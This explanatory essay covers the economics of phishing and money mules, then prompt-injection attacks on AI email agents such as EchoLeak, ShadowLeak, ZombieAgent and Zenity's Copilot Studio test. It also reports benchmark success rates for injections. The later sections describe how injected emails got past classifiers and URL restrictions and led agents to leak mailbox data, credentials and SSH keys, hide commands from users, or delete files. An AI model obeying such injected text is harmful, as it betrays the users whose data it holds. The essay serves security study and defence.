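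One of their examples is a bank customer who has $100 in the account and uses a dog's name as the password. Suppose that 1 percent of customers choose such a password, and that software can find the dog's name for 1 percent of people and the bank username for 1 percent. All three conditions then hold for one person in a million. If 100 attackers try this, they all reach the same account and each gets, on average, a hundredth of its contents. Each attacker's expected income is then a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked. The customer is safe despite a terrible password because too few others have the same weakness to make the attack profitable.

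Florêncio and Herley apply this reasoning to stolen email accounts. An intruder who controls someone's mailbox may be able to reset the password for their bank, but only if the bank uses that address, sends reset links by email and doesn't ask for anything the intruder lacks. Only a tiny fraction of mailboxes may meet every condition, and the intruder's effort on the others is wasted. A thief who steals a password that someone uses for both a social network and a bank has the same problem, because the thief still has to identify the bank and the username.

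Criminals may also ignore a profitable attack because another earns more for the same effort, so demonstrating that an attack works doesn't show that they will use it. Researchers found a way to make a European payment terminal accept a stolen card without the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that criminals had little reason to use this method, since the same terminals accepted American cards that had no PIN protection.

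The percentages in these examples are invented, so they illustrate how an attack could be unprofitable but are not evidence that any particular attack is. Profit also depends heavily on how cheaply an attacker can sort good targets from bad. The contents of a mailbox are nearly worthless if a person has to read them, but may not be if software can pick out the few valuable ones for a fraction of a cent. Florêncio and Herley model only attackers who want money and don't care whose it is. Their model excludes spies, vandals and anyone with a grudge, and it is about consumers, so it may be a poor guide to what a company should expect.

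A more careful attacker can choose a few people and put more work into each. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes this from a scalable attack, whose cost hardly depends on how many people it reaches. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley as saying that in scalable attacks the "rewards are growing linearly and the costs are growing sub-linearly," and that "you attack everyone as often as possible." A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and so needs victims of above-average value. The attacker must also be able to recognise those victims from outside to avoid wasting effort on ordinary ones.

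Each handwritten email in the Braunschweig test took a researcher seven minutes, which at $20 an hour is $2.33 of labour, about 39,000 times the retail price of a spam email. At the test's 24.2 percent click rate for these emails, and with the submission rate, cash-out rate and $500 theft of the illustrative campaign, each delivered email brings in $1.21, so the attacker loses money. The average theft would have to be about $960 to cover the writing alone. A language model can write the email for three cents, which removes most of this cost, but the attacker still has to work through the resulting accounts.

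### Phishing as an overfished commons

Many people can send phishing emails, and they all compete for the same money. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) compare them to trawlers in a fishery that anyone may enter. The fish represent the money that people can be tricked out of, which takes time to replenish. Each theft may reduce this supply by more than the amount stolen, because the victim becomes warier and protects the rest better.

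As phishers' combined effort increases, the amount they can steal year after year rises to a peak and then declines, because they eventually take money faster than victims can replace it. A single phisher with sole access to those victims would stop at the peak or earlier. Independent phishers have no reason to stop there, and newcomers keep joining until the average phisher earns no more than they could elsewhere. By then, total income has fallen to equal total cost.

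The paper therefore predicts that making phishing easier reduces the total amount stolen. A new tool lowers costs, and the first people to use it do well. Others soon copy them, everyone sends more, and the extra effort depletes the pool further. A rise in the volume of phishing email could then be a sign of poor returns. Herley told Dark Reading for *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* that automation turns phishing into unskilled work, which pays poorly.

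The prediction holds only if phishers are already past the peak, where extra effort reduces the total stolen. Herley and Florêncio argue that they must be past it, because newcomers would otherwise keep joining, and note that two-thirds of people in one survey had already received a phishing email. But if phishing is costly enough, newcomers will stop joining before the peak, and cheaper phishing would then mean more theft. The paper mentions this exception but too quickly treats it as a case where phishing could hardly exist. A costly fishery can still support some boats. The early profits may also matter a great deal to victims, even if they don't last. In the Klondike, one of the paper's examples of how fast people exploit an opportunity, prospectors took about two years to exhaust most of the gold.

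Herley and Florêncio estimated annual American losses to phishing, and their result suggests that phishers earn little. They took 0.37 percent of 165 million internet users as the number who type a password into a phishing site each year, assumed that half of them lose money, and used a median loss of $200. The result is $61 million, about a fiftieth of a widely quoted estimate from the research firm Gartner. Divided among the 113,000 participants that another team had counted in underground markets, that is about $540 each.

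They were right to distrust the larger figures. In one government survey of identity theft, including a single respondent's doubtful claim of $485,000 would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. But multiplying the number of victims by the median loss ignores the large losses that may make up most of the total. Using Gartner's mean loss of $886 would give a total of about $270 million. The 113,000 figure also counts market participants rather than phishers, so the $540 average is very rough.

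Moriarty (2009), in a reply on a security mailing list, objected to calling such incomes poor, because less than the American minimum wage can provide a good living in many developing countries. The model allows for this, because it compares phishing with what each person could otherwise earn and predicts that people with worse alternatives will drive out those with better ones. But "profitless" is a misleading word for what could be someone's best available job. Average incomes also hide the high earners. Oest and colleagues found that a tenth of phishing attacks drew 89 percent of the victims, so a few skilled phishers may earn a lot while most earn little.

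Herley (2013) showed in *Small World* that several attackers who pick targets using the same clues always extract less in total than one attacker would alone, because they keep choosing the same people. The loss grows as the density of victims falls.

### Getting the money out

Payment, the last stage of the funnel, may limit attackers more than any click rate. Merchants who sell through spam, such as Storm's pharmacy, need a bank to process card payments. Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, bought goods from shops advertised in spam and traced the payments. A handful of banks processed payments for 95 percent of the spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software they studied. A shop can replace a blocked web address in minutes, but finding another willing bank is much harder. Pressure on a few banks could therefore disrupt these merchants more than blocking thousands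 of addresses, at least until they find new banks.

A thief with a stolen banking password isn't selling goods, but faces a different obstacle because banks can reverse transfers. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2012) explains that a US rule, Regulation E, entitles consumers to recover money taken with a stolen password. A customer can disown any transfer that needed only a password. Transfers that can't be reversed generally require something more, such as appearing in person, which a thief can't easily do in the victim's name.

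Thieves get round this with money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often believing the job is legitimate. The thief transfers money from the victim's account to the mule's. The mule keeps a commission and sends the rest to the thief by an irreversible method. When the victim complains, the bank reverses the first transfer but can't recover the second, and the mule has to make up the difference. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the thief has really stolen from the mule. The thief used the victim's password to make a deposit that persuaded the mule to send real money.

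In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley argued that the bottleneck is recruiting mules, not obtaining passwords. The price of stolen passwords seems to support them. Softpedia's *Researchers Bank Fraudsters Steal from Mules Not Account Holders* reports their figure of $5 for access to an account containing $5,000, and buyers would surely pay more if they could easily empty it. But the two had themselves questioned such prices in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*. They doubted that anyone would sell valuable credentials for a small fraction of their worth, so a low asking price may mean only that the seller is dishonest or the credentials are bad.

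The claim that mules bear the losses fits consumers better than businesses. *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) relays an objection from the journalist Brian Krebs that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for their own losses. Krebs on Security (2019) describes Krebs phoning companies to warn them that a gang was draining their payroll accounts. That gang also relied on mules, so mules are still the bottleneck when businesses bear the losses. A company tricked into paying a false invoice can't simply disown the payment, because it made the payment itself, but the fraudster still needs an account to receive the money.

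A shortage of mules also changes the return per message. The formula holds the cash-out rate fixed, so doubling the number of stolen passwords doubles the money. But if the attacker in the illustrative campaign has only enough mules for ten transfers, 400 compromised accounts will earn the same $5,000 as 200 did, because the cash-out rate will fall from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. A higher click rate will then increase earnings only if it brings in accounts with more money to steal.

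## Attacks that need no click, and attacks that need no user at all

A zero-click attack would skip the stage of the phishing funnel at which 96 percent of the generic emails delivered in the Braunschweig test failed. But most published attacks on email assistants still depend on a person in some way, including several that their discoverers call zero-click. There are four cases:

1. The user asks for a summary of the attacker's email and then acts on what the summary says.
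2. The user asks the assistant about something else, and the assistant finds the attacker's text while searching for an answer.
3. The user gives the assistant a broad job, such as going through the day's email, and the attacker's email is among the messages it reads.
4. The user asks for nothing, because the arriving email starts the agent.

### A false warning in a Gmail summary

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) described an attack on the email summaries that Google's Gemini writes in Gmail. The attacker's email contained a passage in white or zero-size type, which Gemini could read but the recipient couldn't see. When the recipient opened the email and asked for a summary, Gemini ended it with a warning that the recipient's password had been stolen and a phone number to call.

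Gemini only read one email and summarized it. It could not send anything, so the attacker got a password only if the recipient called the number and gave it away. The victim has to do more than in an ordinary phishing attack, and Figueroa does not call the attack zero-click, noting that it "still needs user interaction". The attacker gains elsewhere, because the email has no link or attachment for a filter to inspect. The warning also seems to come from Google instead of a stranger, which could make people more likely to believe it, though Figueroa did not measure this effect.

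Google responded by updating its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). It also said it had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack (TechBriefly, 2025). Figueroa was less reassured, because researchers had reported similar attacks in 2024 and the technique still worked after Google's earlier countermeasures. Forcepoint X-Labs has since used hidden text to alter summaries in a laboratory test (described by ReversingLabs). Its summariser had no safeguards, so the result is little guide to how well Google's safeguards work.

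### EchoLeak and the unrelated question

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers a question by searching the user's mailbox, files and chats and passing what it finds to a language model. EchoLeak, listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711, exploited that search. Researchers at the startup Aim Security discovered it, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked.

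The attacker began by emailing an employee. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by phrasing theirs as a request to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant. An attacker can't know what that question will be, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on common workplace subjects, such as leave and the induction of new staff, and repeated the instructions in each one. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

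At that point the model had the attacker's text and the employee's internal documents in the same input. Following the injected instructions, it picked out the most sensitive information and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot's filter normally removed outside links but missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's browser then tried to load the image automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch an outside address on request, and it carried the data to the attacker's server. Copilot could not send email, so the attack used only its permission to read the employee's data and the browser's automatic loading of images.

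Ravia correctly says the attack does not depend on any specific user behaviour, but the employee still has to ask Copilot something. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, assumes a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. An employee who never used it would have been safe. The employee's question also limited what the attacker could take, because only material already in the model's input could leak, such as the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had just retrieved.

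Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. When the researchers went public on 11 June, Fortune (2025) reported it as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is right in the sense that it worked against a widely used product. No criminal is known to have used it, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed it affected no customers.

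*The Silent Exfiltration* (Rousseau, Regalado and Pidathala, 2025), published that August by the security company Straiker, makes a bolder claim. It begins with an email that a chief executive never opens. An agent linked to the inbox reads the email and leaks files from Google Drive. The paper's detailed example is much closer to EchoLeak. The attacker shares a document with an employee, and it stays in the employee's Drive if the employee opens it. Later the employee asks an agent to find a guide to securing Linux computers and check that it works. The agent finds the attacker's document and follows its "preliminary steps", searching Drive for an SSH key (a file that lets its holder log in to a server) and sending the key to an outside website. It asks the employee whether to go ahead with securing the computer only after it has sent the key.

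So the employee opened the document and later made the request that led the agent to it. Rousseau and colleagues also say that an agent leaked inbox threads and Drive files while summarising incoming mail, with no action by the user. That would be an attack that needs no user at all, but they do not describe its steps. They rebuilt the example in their laboratory from weaknesses they had seen in customers' systems. They name no vulnerable product and report no fix.

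### ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and the broad request

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and let it browse the web in the same task. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) showed that an outsider could use this combination to take data from the mailbox.

Radware, a security company, sent its test account an email that looked like a note about a company restructuring. Nothing happened until the user asked the agent to research that day's emails about a new-employee process. The agent then read the attacker's email alongside a genuine one from the personnel department. It took an employee's name and address from the genuine email, encoded them, added them to a URL on the attacker's server, and opened it. The user had granted both permissions, reading mail and opening web pages, for the research. The data left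 from OpenAI's servers without passing through the user's browser, so an employer monitoring its own network could not have seen it.

The attack took many attempts to build. The agent refused direct requests to send personal data, and it looked up suspicious web addresses instead of opening them. The researchers asked the agent about its tools and studied the reasoning it displayed until they found wording that worked. A criminal could test an attack the same way on their own ChatGPT account before emailing anyone.

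OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it. It also stopped ChatGPT from altering a web address before opening it, so the model could no longer add stolen data to the address. Radware's *ZombieAgent* attack got round this restriction with an email that contained a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened these addresses in the order that spelled out the data. Radware reported this second flaw on 26 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

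ZombieAgent also required less from the user. Any request that involved Gmail could make ChatGPT read the attacker's email, whereas ShadowLeak needed a research task over the inbox. Radware also showed that if the user shared a malicious file with ChatGPT once, the model stored the attacker's instructions in its memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. From then on, it read the attacker's email before answering any message, even one unrelated to email.

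A broad request to an agent can lead to damage even if no data is stolen. *From Inbox to Wipeout* (Rousseau, 2025) describes a user who tells Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to check their email and complete their recent organisation tasks. In one email, an attacker posing as a colleague politely asks for a shared Google Drive to be tidied. Comet treats this as one of the tasks and moves real files to the trash without an approval prompt. Rousseau calls the attack zero-click, but the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks it found in the mailbox and had not said whose. Rousseau reports no fix. A thief would gain nothing directly from the deletion, but it might serve the aims of a vandal or someone with a grudge.

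### When the email starts the agent

In October 2024, Microsoft released a video of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent started whenever a customer's email arrived, looked up the firm's past work with that customer and emailed the most suitable consultant. Researchers at the security company Zenity built a simplified copy, which they describe in *AgentFlayer*. The copy ran on every new email in one inbox and could look up records in Salesforce (software for storing customer data) and send email.

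Researchers at Zenity Labs then emailed the agent as strangers. One email got it to reply with the names of its reference files, and another got it to list its tools. They used those details in a third email, and within seconds the agent returned the full contents of a file showing which employee handled each account. A fourth made it fetch customer records from Salesforce and send back as many as would fit in one message. The agent needed permission to read records and send mail for its normal work, and it sent the data out in an ordinary reply.

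Nobody at the company had to do anything between the email's arrival and the loss. The attacker also learned almost at once whether each email had worked and could use each answer to write the next email, whereas in EchoLeak the attacker might have had to wait weeks for an employee to ask the right question.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on 24 April 2025, two months after Zenity reported it, and paid an $8,000 reward. Zenity's tests suggest the fix was mainly a classifier that blocked its researchers' emails, and the researchers expect other wordings to get through. They advise companies to limit the addresses that can trigger an agent. That would work for an internal mailbox but not for a customer-service mailbox, which has to accept mail from strangers.

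Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) is cautious about exaggeration in security companies' reports but calls Zenity's "sobering reading". The customer data belonged to Zenity's copy of McKinsey's agent, so the test shows that Copilot Studio allowed such an attack. It doesn't show that McKinsey's agent would have leaked data, because that agent may have had safeguards that the copy lacked.

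The strongest demonstration from 2026 needed no hidden text. *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), from the security company Varonis, tested an email agent using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in four phishing simulations. The agent spotted fake gift-card links and malicious apps that asked for access to the account. But when the attacker posed as a colleague, it gave away cloud-computing credentials and a file on 247 customers, according to The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys*. The credentials went to an outside Gmail address. All of the data was invented, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into leaking credentials in phishing simulation*.

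This attack was closer to the false invoice in the earlier example than to a disguised injection. A filter that looks for text addressed to a model would find little to flag in a colleague's request for a file. A vendor also had no single bug to patch, because the agent had permission to read the mailbox and forward its contents, and it used that permission for the wrong person. An approval prompt, or a rule against sending credentials outside the company, could have stopped the attack.

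A second finding from 2026 concerns a commercial product attacked through web forms rather than email. According to Claw Times, the security company Capsule Security found that Copilot Studio agents could leak data when they processed forms submitted through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Microsoft patched the flaw, ShareLeak, on 15 January 2026, but the patch did not fully prevent the leak. Capsule found a similar weakness in Salesforce's agents, and Salesforce responded by requiring human confirmation by default for actions involving email. This requirement removes the attacker's main advantage, but makes the agent less useful to customers who wanted it to work alone.

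### Agents that only draft or only label

Suppose an agent triggered by incoming email can write draft replies but cannot send them. A stranger's email can start it with no user present and make it copy confidential material into a draft addressed to the stranger. Someone still has to press send, but a busy person may check their assistant's draft less carefully than a stranger's link. Approval prompts have the same weakness. *Nothing to See Here* (Padilla Soqui, 2026) describes a malicious email that led an agent to hide its commands and get its user to approve the theft of SSH keys.

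A draft could also leak data before anyone sends it. The security company PromptArmor attacked the assistant in Superhuman, an email program, with a message that the user had not opened. The assistant put text from other emails into the address of an image, and the program sent that text out when it displayed the answer. One answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. Willison reports in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that the user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail, and that Superhuman issued a fix. If a drafting agent can insert images of this kind, and the mail program loads them, a person may leak the data just by looking at the draft. If the agent can open web pages while it prepares the reply, as ChatGPT could in ShadowLeak, it may leak the data before the draft exists. Preventing an agent from sending email therefore protects a mailbox only if the agent has no other way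 to send data out.

An agent that can only label mail offers an attacker less. Instructions injected into an email might lead the agent to mark it as urgent, or as coming from a known supplier. This would meet the usual definition of a zero-click attack, because the agent has carried out the attacker's instruction without the victim clicking or opening anything. But the attacker gains nothing until a person reads the email and is deceived by it.

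An agent that labels email can do more harm if other software acts on the labels. For example, if a company automatically sends every email labeled as an approved invoice to its payment system, the agent's label could start a payment. An agent might also hide a bank's fraud warning if it can relabel or archive emails from other senders. If it can act only on the email it is processing, it can do no more than misfile the attacker's message.

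The usual definition of a no-click attack covers only how the attack starts. For an attacker's income, the better test is whether anyone has to act between when the email arrives and when the attacker receives something of value. Someone still has to act if the agent can only write drafts, or if it only applies labels that people see.

### Where the human action went

By this test, only the Zenity and Varonis demonstrations showed email attacks that needed no human action. The others still needed a person to act, but at a different point.

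| Attack | Made public | What a person still had to do | How data left | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail summary | 10 July 2025 | Open the email, ask for a summary, call the number | The victim gave it by phone | Google updated its models | Figueroa |
| EchoLeak | 11 June 2025 | Ask Copilot a question on a matching subject | Image in the answer | May 2025 | Reddy and Gujral |
| Straiker's Drive attack | 5 August 2025 | Open a shared document, later ask for one like it | Agent sent it to a website | None reported | Rousseau and colleagues |
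| ShadowLeak | 18 September 2025 | Ask for research on the day's email | Agent opened a web address | Early August 2025 | Radware |
| Comet | 4 December 2025 | Ask for tasks in the mailbox to be done | None left; agent deleted files | None reported | Rousseau |
| ZombieAgent | 8 January 2026 | Ask for anything involving Gmail | Agent opened a series of web addresses | 16 December 2025 | Radware |
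| Zenity's Copilot Studio agent | 7 July 2025 | Nothing | Reply by email | 24 April 2025 | Zenity Labs |
| Varonis's OpenClaw agent | 9 June 2026 | Nothing | Forwarded by email | No single flaw to patch | Varonis |

None of these researchers reports a real victim. Microsoft also says EchoLeak had none, and the researchers ran the Straiker, Zenity and Varonis examples on their own test systems. The lack of reported victims is less reassuring for ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, because a victim would have seen nothing unusual.

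Attackers can still gain a great deal when an attack depends on the user making a request to the assistant instead of clicking a link. A person who clicks a phishing link has looked at the attacker's message and misjudged it, whereas an employee who asks Copilot about annual leave may not know the message exists. Being able to spot phishing emails therefore gave users no protection against EchoLeak, ShadowLeak or ZombieAgent, although the attacks missed people who never made a suitable request. In the return-per-message formula, the share of users who make such a request while the email is in the mailbox replaces the click rate. None of these researchers measured that share, but among people who use an assistant every day it could be far higher than any click-through rate for generic phishing.

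Scheduled tasks can remove the need for even that request. The user may have set up a daily briefing on new email months before the attacker writes. If the task can also open web pages without approval, an attack like ShadowLeak needs nothing more from the user, and the attacker waits at most a day for the next briefing.

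## How often an injected email makes an agent act

An agent that reads every incoming email may still ignore the instructions in nearly all of them. An injection succeeds only if the text reaches the model, the model follows it, the agent has permission to take the requested action, no rule or person stops the action, and the result reaches the attacker. The chance that a single email succeeds is the product of the probabilities of meeting these five conditions, each calculated among emails that met the earlier conditions. For example, EchoLeak's email might never have reached the model, and Gemini's summariser had no permission to send anything.

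The injection success rate counts the emails that an agent reads and then obeys, so it covers the three middle conditions. Many published tests measure only whether the model obeys, because they give it every tool it needs and nobody reviews its actions.

### A contest to hijack an email assistant

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) measured nearly the whole chain from injected email to agent action. The organisers, most of them at Microsoft, ran a public contest in which people sent emails to a simulated assistant. The assistant used one of two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A simulated user then asked it to summarise recent mail or answer a question about a project. An attack succeeded if the assistant used its email tool to send a particular word to a particular address. On the hardest of the four levels, the assistant had to find a profit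 forecast in someone else's email and send that. The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025 and drew 839 participants, who made 461,640 submissions.

The participants had some advantages over a criminal. They knew how the defences worked, they learned after each attempt which conditions it had met, and they could fail without penalty. But they could not see the assistant's answers, and the organisers kept the exact name of the sending tool secret.

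The organisers tested four defences separately and then all together. Spotlighting marks the text of the emails, for instance by replacing the spaces with a random string, and adds an instruction telling the model not to obey marked text. Prompt Shield, a Microsoft product, is a classifier that detects injections from the text alone. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails for signs that the model has taken on a new task. The fourth defence uses a language model to check whether an email contains an injection.

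In the first phase, participants sent about 371,000 emails and the assistant retrieved 362,000 of them. The table gives rounded counts of how many of those emails reached each later stage.

| Stage | No defence raised an alarm | A defence raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant retrieved the email | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant used the sending tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| It chose the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
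| It also sent the right content | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only 3,000 emails, or 0.8 percent of those sent, succeeded from end to end (bottom of the middle column). Very few failed at retrieval, partly because the assistant always read the attacker's email on two of the levels. Many more failed at the last condition, which most tests ignore, that the assistant send the right content to the right address. Of the emails that made the assistant use its sending tool without raising an alarm, 58 percent failed this condition.

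The alarms stopped about seven in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Without them, 24,400 emails would have succeeded, or 6.7 percent of those the assistant retrieved. Emails that raised an alarm were about seven times as likely to have produced the result the attacker wanted as those that did not. Attackers may therefore face a trade-off, because instructions clear enough for the model to follow are often easy for a detector to flag. Spotlighting may also explain part of the gap, since it raises no alarms and, on longer inputs, stopped Phi-3 from acting on almost any of the emails.

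The 0.8 percent is an average over every submission, including many rough drafts, whereas a criminal would send the finished version. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted the share of teams that eventually beat each defence. On the hardest level against GPT-4o-mini, 60 percent of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier succeeded, compared with 32 percent for the language-model judge and 17 percent for all the defences combined. Before the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks, and no team then beat GPT-4o-mini with every defence in place.

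Many of the successful emails looked like ordinary work mail, such as a chatty note from a supposed colleague about a forgotten confirmation. This helps explain why the text classifiers detected only 60 to 68 percent of the first-phase emails that had triggered the sending tool, while the language-model judge, which is much more expensive to run, detected 99.4 percent.

The researchers later replayed attacks from the contest on other models, counting any unauthorised use of the sending tool as a success. The success rate was 58 percent against GPT-4o, 47 percent against GPT-5 mini, and 22.8 percent against GPT-5 with its reasoning set high. These rates are well above the contest's, probably because the replayed emails had already worked on another model. Even so, they suggest that easier tests may understate the risk. The success rate against GPT-5 had been at most 0.2 percent on other benchmarks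 for agents, most of which rely on a limited set of template attacks.

Attackers may be able to use a language model instead of hundreds of human volunteers to write such emails. The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the successful techniques into 12 families and write 500 new attacks from them, without revising any that failed. Of these, 90 (18 percent) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2 percent) worked on GPT-5.2.

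### Success rates for newer agents

Injection success rates from late 2026 range from zero to more than a quarter, and much of the spread comes from differences in test design. Some tests use fixed attacks, in which the attacker writes every message in advance, while others use adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises a message after seeing how the agent responded. Some tests also give the attacker several attempts and report the chance that at least one works, which is at least as high as the rate for a single attempt.

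OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most relevant recent figures on email. They cover dots, the always-on agents OpenAI launched in September 2026. A dot has its own browser and connected tools. It works without waiting for a request and comes across new email as it does so, which makes it close to an agent triggered by incoming email. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, wrote emails with realistic senders, designed to make a dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert a payment.

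OpenAI ran 100 simulations that each delivered 500 emails to a dot, 166 of them fixed attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a separate adaptive test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email using the dot's responses and tool calls, which a real attacker would rarely see in full. All 2,638 of its attempts also failed.

The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded. If all 16,600 attempts were independent, the result would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate of up to about 0.018 percent, or one in 5,500. But the 166 attacks in each simulation had the same author and arrived in the same mailbox, so they were probably not independent. If each simulation counts as one trial, zero successes in 100 trials are compatible with an attack succeeding in as many as 3 percent of mailboxes that receive a similar set of attacks.

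A real inbox might also be harder to defend. A third of the simulated mail was malicious, which could have made the agent less likely to follow injected instructions than it would be after a month of harmless messages. OpenAI had trained the underlying model against GPT-Red, so attacks unlike GPT-Red's might succeed more often.

OpenAI's human testers often posed as colleagues. Hidden instructions and malicious attachments generally failed, but the testers found problems with when dots asked for confirmation and how they handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI changed its policies until the scenarios it retested had safe outcomes. It acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain. Exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several apps.

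Tests that include coding and browsing have produced more successful attacks. On OpenAI's test of injections in third-party content, the attack success rate fell from 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, collects attacks through public competitions, including one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran. OpenAI tested both models on 1,810 fixed attacks from the 2026 competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tool use. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0 percent for Sol and 8.5 percent for Astra.

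In a test commissioned by Anthropic and published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each on coding agents with browser access. None of the 720 attempts worked on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on, and only 0.09 percent worked with it off. The researchers had tuned the attacks to an older Claude model and kept them fixed, so an attacker who tuned them to the newer models might have had more success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a still newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes it as the company's most robust so far on an external injection benchmark. Adaptive attacks on coding agents have also become less successful. In a test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario, they worked 2.09 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.41 percent on Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026).

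A single model can look safe or vulnerable depending on the test. NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on OpenAI's older test of injections through connected services and 0.910 out of 1 on a test of function calling. OpenAI has since dropped both tests because recent models do too well on them. In Trajectory Labs' test, the same model acted on 5.83 percent of attacks when an automated reviewer checked its actions and 19.03 percent when it had full access. With 15 attempts at Gray Swan's attacks, the figure was 27.0 percent. These percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

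The attacker's skill also has a large effect. OpenAI tested GPT-Red, an automated attacker, against the older GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. Rates from competitions with human attackers could therefore understate what a good automated attacker would achieve, although criminals don't have GPT-Red.

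The table separates the email results from the others. Success rates are per attempt unless it states otherwise.

| Setting | Attacks | Agent or model | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Adaptive, by people | Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, with defences | 0.8% | Abdelnabi and colleagues |
| Email | Fixed, replayed from the contest | GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.8% | Abdelnabi and colleagues |
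| Email | Fixed, by GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | 2% | Abdelnabi and colleagues |
| Email | Fixed, by GPT-Red | Dots | 0 of 16,600 | OpenAI |
| Email | Adaptive, by GPT-Red | Dots | 0 of 2,638 | OpenAI |
| Third-party content of various kinds | Automated, by GPT-Red | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Coding, computer use and other tools | Fixed | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% within 15 attempts | OpenAI |
| Coding agent with a browser | Fixed | Claude Fable 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 | Anthropic |
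| Coding agent with a browser | Fixed | GPT-5.6 Sol, automated reviewer | 5.83% | Anthropic |
| Coding | Adaptive | Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% in a test with 200 attempts per scenario | Digital Applied |

### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

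If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6 percent after ten attempts and about 63 percent after 100. At 0.21 percent, Astra's rate on OpenAI's own test, it would be 19 percent after 100 attempts. A low success rate per email can therefore be poor protection for someone an attacker targets repeatedly.

Repeated attempts on one model are not independent. A model that ignores an email once will probably ignore the same email the next time, and slightly different wordings tend to fail for the same reasons. As an extreme case, suppose that one agent in 100 obeys every injection because of how its owner set it up, and the other 99 never obey. An attacker who picks an agent at random then has a 1 percent chance of success, whether they send it one email or 100.

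Results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, fall between these extremes. SuperAlign relays figures from Anthropic's tests of the model operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6 percent, about what eight attempts would have achieved if they were independent. With safeguards on, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, so the setting mattered more than the number of attempts.

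Few developers have published figures like these. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only Anthropic gave results for both single and repeated attempts. OpenAI now reports a 15-attempt figure through the Gray Swan test.

Attempts can also depend on one another in a way that helps the attacker, who can learn from failures. Teams in the LLMail-Inject contest that eventually beat the text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success. Those that beat TaskTracker averaged 159, and those that beat the language-model judge averaged 506. A few teams needed far more than the average, so most teams probably needed fewer.

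Criminals will often get less feedback than those teams did, unless the agent replies to them, as Zenity's did, or they can practise on their own copy of the product. Trying repeatedly on a real target also carries a risk, because dots commonly withheld the risky action and notified the user, who could then block the sender.

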